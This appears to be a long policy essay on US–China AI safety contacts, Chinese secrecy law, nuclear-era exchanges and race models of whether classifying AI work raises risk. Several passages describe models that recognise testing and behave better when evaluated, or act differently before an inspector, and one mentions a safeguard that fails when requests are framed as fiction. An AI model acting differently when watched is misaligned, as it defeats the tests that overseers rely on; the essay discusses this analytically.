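The Chinese and American governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Talks resumed in September 2026, when the two sides held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry, as cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US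 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), officials planned to go further at the November round in Shenzhen by sharing testing methods and creating a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. It is not publicly clear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement.

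If the two governments share testing methods, Chinese safety researchers could help prepare the material and perhaps join the delegation. Officials would choose the participants and topics. A method for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested would be a reasonable subject, since both governments need reliable tests. Test results for a particular police or military model would be much harder to share.

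Companies have been less willing to meet American officials. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology firms refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. At the time, the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models, so the firms had commercial and political reasons to refuse, apart from anything secrecy law required.

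### Joint papers and conferences

The available counts of joint papers cover AI research in general, and there appears to be no published count for safety research. The 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index found that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. China revised its Counter-espionage Law in 2023, so the revision cannot explain the slowdown. The pandemic and American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties are more likely causes.

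More recent figures suggest that joint work has continued at a low level. The magazine *WIRED* examined papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024, or about 3% in both years. This stable share is weak evidence that travel is still easy, because the papers predate the wider travel controls of 2026 and scientists can write a paper together without ever meeting.

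There appear to be no public figures on how many researchers from China have attended foreign AI conferences since May 2026, when the press reported that the travel controls had spread beyond DeepSeek. The next large test of attendance will be NeurIPS, which has scheduled 102 workshops for 11 to 13 December, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). Researchers who cannot get an American visa could go to Sydney or Paris instead, but that would not help company staff whose employer refuses permission for any foreign trip.

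Even good attendance figures would not show why a researcher missed a conference. Her employer may have refused the trip, but she may also have been unable to get a visa, had a grant that did not cover the fare, or had a colleague present the paper. To measure the effect of the travel controls, someone would have to compare company staff with university researchers before and after May 2026, and ask absent authors why they did not attend. Those under unpublished restrictions might not answer honestly.

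### American barriers

The United States also makes contact difficult. Since June 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers whose past or present institutions support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which links civilian technology to the armed forces. By that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. A Chinese safety researcher whose employer has approved a trip to a meeting in Berkeley may therefore still be unable to attend.

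Hiring has also become harder. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which companies use to employ skilled foreigners. China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered large grants. But for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Few American safety researchers therefore work in China, where they could meet colleagues who cannot travel.

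American export controls affect some of the institutions that host safety discussions. The Commerce Department added the AI company Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped organise the 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. An American needs a licence to send controlled technology to a listed organisation. The listing does not forbid conversation, and American export rules generally exempt published research. But university lawyers may advise against a joint project, because sharing unpublished code or access to powerful chips could require a licence.

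Sanctions can affect who reviews and submits papers. In May 2019 the engineering association IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers, then reversed this within days, after Chinese scientists protested. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced broad limits on submissions from institutions under American sanctions, then narrowed them after Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott. These changes suggest that both organisations had restricted more than the law required. Cautious Chinese employers may likewise restrict their staff more than secrecy law requires.

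The restrictions have some justification. Yaqiu Wang, in ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), accepts that the threat of Chinese espionage is real, but argues that it should not lead to the wrongful persecution of Chinese scientists and students. A researcher in Beijing may need her employer's approval to leave China and a visa to enter the United States, and a refusal of either keeps her at home. A fall in visits to the United States would therefore be weak evidence of the effect of Chinese secrecy law unless visits to countries with easier visas also fell.

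### What nuclear weapons scientists were allowed to discuss

Some foreign contact could continue even after classification. Scientists in China's nuclear weapons programme met their American counterparts for years, although few subjects are more secret.

The regular talks began in 1988. The American side was a committee of the National Academy of Sciences on international security and arms control. The Chinese group worked under the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, an organisation with close ties to the Communist Party's foreign affairs system. Many of its members came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They could hardly have taken part without official permission. Hu Side, a former head of that academy, later led the group. The two sides discussed arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and a ban on nuclear tests,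 but not warhead design.

Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, made the first of several visits to Chinese nuclear facilities in 1990. His hosts showed him laboratories and the test site at Lop Nur. They may have wanted to deter an attack by showing the United States that their weapons worked. When Stillman wrote a book about what he had seen, the American government refused to clear parts of it for publication, and a federal judge upheld the refusal in 2007.

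In the mid-1990s the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began direct exchanges with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics and other nuclear institutes. The Clinton administration approved the programme and the Energy Department supervised it. The laboratories concentrated on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, controlling nuclear exports, and checking compliance with arms-control agreements. Both countries wanted to keep plutonium from thieves, and they could compare locks, sensors and record systems without revealing how their weapons worked.

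The most concrete result came in July 1998, when the laboratories demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. The academy talks also produced a Chinese-English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, published in 2008. The exchanges trained Chinese specialists in arms control, and some participants believe they helped China to accept the nuclear test ban it signed in 1996. That effect is hard to prove, because China's leaders had diplomatic reasons to sign and had just completed a final series of tests.

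The laboratory exchanges ended after American politicians accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged in a report that China had obtained design information on advanced American warheads. That year the Energy Department dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, and prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the government's treatment of him. Congress also restricted visits to the laboratories by people from sensitive countries.

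The concern about leaks had some basis, although scholars at Stanford criticised the Cox report for errors and weak reasoning. An American intelligence assessment in April 1999 concluded that China had obtained classified information about American weapons through espionage. It also listed contact with scientists, conferences, publications and China's own research as sources of progress, and said that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. Officials who want to restrict contact between AI researchers can likewise argue today that contact leaks information, and this is difficult to refute because useful technical conversation nearly always conveys some.

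Cooperation later resumed on the safest subject, nuclear material security. The two governments held another demonstration of it in Beijing in October 2005 and opened a training centre there in 2016. This work depended on agreements between government agencies, and individual scientists could not have restarted it.

So classification did not end contact, but it determined who could take part, what they could discuss and when. The timing is the least encouraging part of the comparison, because China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and the regular talks began 24 years later. A similar delay in AI would span many generations of models.

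Information that is safe to share is also harder to separate from secrets in AI than in nuclear security. Describing how plutonium is guarded reveals little about a warhead, but a good test of a dangerous AI ability may reveal what the model can do and how to make it do so. Governments may also have less reason to disclose faults in AI models. Showing a rival that a weapon works can strengthen deterrence, but showing that a model misbehaves outside tests could invite an attack. The most promising subjects for AI exchanges are therefore ones where both sides face the same outside threat or need the same tool, such as preventing theft of model weights, keeping terrorists from misusing models, or checking whether a test can be trusted.

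### What could reach the colleague in London

If the hypothetical researcher's company paid for the work, has released the model and lets her share the finding, personal contact could be enough. She and her colleague could write a joint paper using only the public model. Her employer might still want to approve the paper and any trip to London.

If she has an unclassified contract with the police, she should leave out the details of the police work unless both the police and her company agree to release them. Her colleague can help by not asking for them, and by sending her his own published results without expecting anything in return.

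If the project is classified, she could still discuss published research with him, though she would have to tell her secrecy office first if her post is also classified. She could not tell him about the fault, even in general terms, if that would reveal a secret point of the project. Her company could apply under Article 37 to share the result, and a provincial department might be able to approve the application if the result is at the lowest secrecy level. But the company would have to explain why a foreigner needed to know about a fault in a police system, and few managers would want to sign that application.

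A dialogue between senior scientists offers a better chance. The researcher could brief a Chinese participant who already has access to the project, and the participant could propose test-aware models as a topic, citing only public work such as the Fudan paper. The foreign participants would learn that their Chinese counterparts took the problem seriously, and both sides could work on better tests. The Chinese participant would need official approval to say that the concern came from a classified project.

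If the danger were urgent, Chinese officials could send a warning through the planned incident channel without naming the client or the model. That channel connects Beijing with Washington, so her colleague in London would hear of the warning only if the American government told the British government or published it. He would probably not learn which laboratory had found the fault, and he could not ask her.

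## How much AI work would be classified, and whether secrecy makes it less safe

The case that a classified AI programme would make AI more dangerous by silencing safety researchers rests on four premises:

1. The Chinese state would classify its frontier AI work.
2. Classification would cover safety findings as well as the models' abilities.
3. Secrecy law would silence researchers who would otherwise speak.
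4. Less openness about AI makes a disaster more likely.

The conclusion holds only if all four premises are true. If the state classified only a few military models, for example, most researchers could keep working as before. The law would also change little if researchers would have kept quiet without it.

### Three degrees of classification

The state could classify AI work to very different extents.

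| Degree | What would be secret | Whom it would bind | What safety researchers could still do openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Frontier models, training methods, data and test results | Nearly everyone at the leading laboratories | Study older or foreign models |
| Walled-off unit | Models built for the armed forces, the security services or core government work | The unit's staff and contractors | Work normally on commercial models |
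| Weights and selected results | Weights of the strongest models, and results such as scores on weapons-related tests | Staff with access to them | Publish methods and most findings |

China has classified a whole programme before. In January 1955 its leaders decided to build nuclear weapons, and from 1958 engineers built a weapons base, Factory 221, on the grasslands of Qinghai province under the cover name Qinghai Mining Zone. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design of the first bomb, could not tell his wife where he was going or what he would do, and Chinese newspapers did not describe his role until 1986. The missile programme, begun under the defence ministry in 1956, was also secret. Because a deterrent works only if others know about it, the government announced its first nuclear test on the day it took place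 in October 1964.

The nuclear precedent shows that the Chinese state can keep thousands of scientists silent for decades, but the state was the only customer for the bomb. AI companies need users, investors and recruits, and they attract many of them by releasing models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese developers have too few advanced chips to serve every user while also training new models, so they benefit when others run the models on their own hardware. Open models also put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut the high prices of American companies. China would lose most of these benefits if it classified all frontier work.

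China has also kept a strategic technology, supercomputing, partly secret. By 2021 it had supercomputers that could do a billion billion calculations a second, but their operators never entered them in TOP500, the public ranking of the fastest machines, probably to avoid American sanctions. It is not publicly known whether any details of the machines are state secrets. A Chinese team still won a leading international computing prize in 2021 for a simulation it had run on one of them, so scientists could evidently publish what they did with a machine while saying little about the machine itself.

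A walled-off unit therefore looks the most likely of the three. It would protect what the state most wants to hide without shutting down a profitable industry, and military AI projects probably work this way already. This could change if AI became so important to the military that the leadership no longer cared about the commercial cost.

### Signs of tighter limits in 2026

Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai took part in the talks about restricting exports of advanced models that became public in July, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Worry about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had added to the pressure. That month, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might be about to change, because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were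 quickly catching up with the frontier.

On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster does not read this as a firm commitment to open weights, as some observers did, because Xi turned next to security and control and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The government can stop a company from releasing any model, so it must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

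Webster also doubts the common prediction that the Party will close models because dissidents might use them. Dissidents trying to reach many people online in China would face identity checks and surveillance, and running the best models at full capacity takes hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger.

The October proposal for AI export controls gives the best public indication of where officials would draw the line. It depends largely on a model's training data and its users:

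- **Training data.** The draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict those trained on "important data", the next category down. Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says this would apply whatever the model's size.
- **Use.** Agents above a certain level of performance would need a licence. The draft would ban their export altogether if they mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports.
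- **Size.** Models with more than two trillion parameters would face restrictions, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Models that are already open would be exempt, and future open releases would get automatic licences.

The rules on data and use are similar to walling off a unit, although an export ban alone does not make anything a state secret. The size threshold is closer to a control on the weights of the strongest models, but for now the automatic licences remove most of its effect.

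The public comment period ended on 15 November. Meanwhile, the commerce and science ministries' *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required companies to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not closing off its models but is making clear that it can. The licensing system supports her conclusion, since officials who grant licences automatically could later stop without a new law.

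### Whether safety findings can be separated from capabilities

A safety test often measures what an army or a foreign intelligence service would want to know. A safety team and a military planner could use the same score to judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network, though the team would see that ability as a risk and the planner would see it as useful. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Their governments learned from it both how much harm the model could do and how good Chinese models had become. Officials who wanted to hide the strength of a classified model would also have to hide its safety tests.

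The October export proposal has the same problem. According to the commerce ministry, the draft would ban the export of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry says the controls are partly meant to keep AI under human control. But safety testers use similar tools to check whether a model could carry out an attack, so the controls could make safety tests harder to share. The draft would exempt technology already public through academic papers, but this would not cover new tests.

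Other findings reveal much less about what a model can do. A general method, such as a better way to search a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, reveals almost nothing about a secret model. An attacker who hears that a safeguard fails when users phrase a request as fiction learns how to misuse the model, but little about how powerful it is.

The hypothetical researcher's result falls between these cases. Her statement that the model behaves better when tested describes its conduct, but the Fudan team found that this behaviour was more common in larger models and in those that reasoned better. A precise score, unlike the general statement, could therefore help a foreign expert estimate how advanced the secret model was.

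Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to inspect sealed containers of weapons plutonium. The detectors took detailed measurements but showed inspectors only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents met the agreed criteria. An AI laboratory could similarly report whether a model had stayed below an agreed danger threshold. Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines could serve as thresholds, although its published evaluation gives much more detail than a green or red light would.

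Pass-or-fail reports would work less well for AI than for plutonium. Reporting that a model had failed a test for cyber offence would reveal that it has the ability, and a series of results would show how fast a programme was advancing. An AI model might also behave differently because an inspector is present.

Officials could therefore separate many safety findings from capabilities, in line with the principle of minimal classification in the 2025 rules. But some of the most urgent findings are among the hardest to separate, such as the discovery that a model has a new ability to attack infrastructure or help design a weapon. Classification would probably leave general safety methods public while hiding evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

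### Whether law or something else keeps researchers quiet

Chinese researchers already face restrictions that do not depend on classification. Fortune's account of the travel controls on AI staff does not mention state secrets. Export law can also restrict researchers. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* suggests that the travel bans in Order 841 may make Chinese companies more cautious about technology exports. A cautious company might forbid even an unclassified technical talk abroad.

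Political control can be far harsher than the law requires. In 1969, during the Cultural Revolution, an explosives accident killed workers at Factory 221. Military investigators treated it and other incidents there as sabotage, persecuted many of the staff and had several executed. Everyone at the base was already bound by secrecy rules, but those rules did not require accidents to be treated as sabotage. After that, engineers had good reason not to report faults, regardless of what the law said.

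Surveys suggest that self-censorship in China is widespread, though none appears to cover AI safety researchers. In a 2019 study, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured support for the Chinese government both with direct questions and with a method that hides individual answers. In the second method, respondents said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and only some lists included the sensitive statement. Direct questions overstated support by roughly 25 percentage points. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars who study China, most of them based abroad. About 9% said the Chinese authorities had invited them "to tea", a euphemism for an interview with security officials, and around 70% considered self-censorship a concern in their field.

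These studies concern politics, which is usually a more sensitive subject than a fault in a chatbot. But they show that people can hold back without a specific legal ban, so a researcher's silence is not in itself evidence that secrecy law caused it.

Isolating the law's effect would require comparing researchers who work on the same subject under the same political conditions, only some of whom are subject to secrecy rules. No such study of Chinese AI research appears to exist. Counts of safety papers are a poor substitute. Monthly output kept rising after the revised State Secrets Law and the rules that followed it took effect, so the revision evidently did not stop the field from growing. But most of these papers concern public models, so the increase is weak evidence of what would happen if the state classified the models themselves.

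The clearest evidence that secrecy orders themselves affect research comes from the United States. During the Second World War, the patent office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, most of which it lifted in 1945. The economist Daniel Gross compared these inventions with similar ones that stayed open and found that secrecy kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. The inventors had applied for patents, so they expected to publish and probably wouldn't have kept their work secret otherwise. Many Chinese AI researchers also publish when they can, so classification would probably have a similar effect on their work, though the size of that effect can't be inferred from the American case.

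The law would add little restraint for most company staff, whose employers already publish few safety results. University researchers have more to lose, but many would stop reporting on the newest models simply because they could no longer obtain them. The law would restrain insiders most if they had found something serious and were willing to risk their jobs, but not prison, to report it.

### What secrecy costs and what it protects

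Secrecy can stop a warning from reaching the people who need it. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina nuclear power station in Soviet Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told other stations with the same kind of reactor that they would correct the problem, but they had not done so by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. The operators there did not understand how dangerous it was. Outside scientists could have pressed for changes if they had known about the measurements, but Soviet secrecy gave them little chance to find out.

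Secret programmes can still be safe. The US Navy keeps its reactor designs classified and has operated its reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had several fatal reactor accidents. The American programme had a powerful central office that set standards, inspected ships and could remove officers who failed. A classified AI programme could copy this by giving an internal safety team access to everything and the authority to stop a project. It would still lose the chance for outsiders to notice what the team had missed. That loss matters more for AI because nobody yet understands AI models as well as engineers understand reactors.

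Secrecy also prevents harm. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They cannot withdraw it if a later test shows that it can help someone attack a power grid. Strict security would also make it harder for criminals or a rival state to steal an unreleased model.

These benefits come mainly from protecting weights and dangerous details. A laboratory can keep its weights private and still publish how it tests a model, whether the model passed and what went wrong. It can also let approved outsiders test the model through a controlled connection. Classifying all safety findings would add little protection against theft and would prevent most outside review. The exceptions are findings that amount to instructions for misuse.

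Openness can also reassure a rival. In the late 1950s, Soviet secrecy and boasting made the country look much stronger than it was, and American officials feared it would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of those in place to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. Accurate information did not end the arms race, and the United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

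### What rival teams know about each other

The best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that secrecy can sometimes reduce danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
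- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

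The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
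| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

In the column for an enmity of 1, teams that know nothing each have an even chance of winning. Starting from complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but adds one point to the risk of disaster if it wins. The two effects cancel out, so neither team gains by reducing safety.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, because a weak team can win only by taking risks. The more capable team wins. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 1.33, so the winner's average safety is 0.67 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

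If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team only needs to move fast enough to discourage the weaker one, so a larger lead lets it be safer. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take every precaution, but with a lead of 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.2. Close races are common enough that the average risk is 42%.

Researchers in a classified programme would know how capable their own models are but would hide this from rivals. In this example, secrecy would therefore reduce the risk from 42% to 33%. It could not reduce the risk to zero, as in the first row, because a government cannot prevent its own researchers from knowing how good their models are.

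This benefit could easily disappear if secrecy also made the rivals more hostile. The risk is 23% with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, but 33% with secret capabilities and an enmity of 1. According to a footnote in the paper, secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The paper's general claim that more information means more danger also has an exception. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability, but 67% when they know everyone's.

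The model leaves out most of what a safety researcher does. In it, teams know exactly how safe they are, nobody outside finds a fault, and nobody steals an AI system. It covers information about capability, whereas a safety researcher mostly reveals how a team behaves and what is wrong with its system.

A later model adds the possibility that others notice when a team cuts corners. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, teams race over many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategy does best. Careful teams take precautions that reduce their payoff in each round. Careless teams move faster but risk a disaster in which they would lose everything they had gained. If others find out that a team is careless, it loses its benefit for that round.

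Suppose each round is worth 4 units, precautions reduce that by 1, and careless teams move 1.5 times as fast. In a long race where the final prize is small compared with the benefits along the way, and nobody detects carelessness, the model's payoffs favour careful teams only if carelessness carries a disaster risk above about 64%. If others detect a careless team half the time in the same race, the payoffs favour careful teams at every level of risk. But in a short race for an enormous prize, detection hardly matters, because a team that gets caught keeps its chance of winning.

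The two models cover different kinds of secrecy. A team that hides how capable it is may put less pressure on its rivals, but a team that hides whether it takes precautions can skip them without penalty. Classification would probably hide both. Keeping governments' most advanced abilities secret while letting others check their safety practices would do better in both models, but only if the two kinds of information can be separated.

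Neither model can give the real probability of a disaster, since nobody knows the values of enmity, µ or the chance of detection for China and the United States. The models are more useful for showing which assumption an argument about secrecy relies on.

### A classified American programme

Much of the argument applies equally to the United States. Safety findings would be as hard to separate from capabilities there, because the difficulty comes from the tests themselves. The race models also use the same assumptions for all teams, so an American programme that hid its safety practices would create the same danger as a Chinese one.

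Whether the American government would classify frontier AI is just as uncertain. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI as capable as people at all mental tasks. Leading American companies already keep the weights of their best models private, so classifying the weights would change less for outsiders than it would in China. But the companies also sell access to these models, so they have a strong reason to resist full classification. In 2026 the Commerce Department put an export-control order on Anthropic's core AI model and then withdrew the order, according to the Shenzhen trade promotion centre's weekly bulletin of 6 July.

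American law gives open science somewhat more protection. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This rule would probably protect a general study of why models behave differently when tested, but probably not a test of a model that the army planned to use.

The same secrecy rule could silence more AI researchers in the United States than in China, even though the Chinese penalties are heavier. American researchers can criticise the government or their former employer in public with little fear of the police, although confidentiality agreements and career worries hold some of them back. Classification would take away a freedom that they use, whereas Chinese researchers have less of that freedom to begin with.
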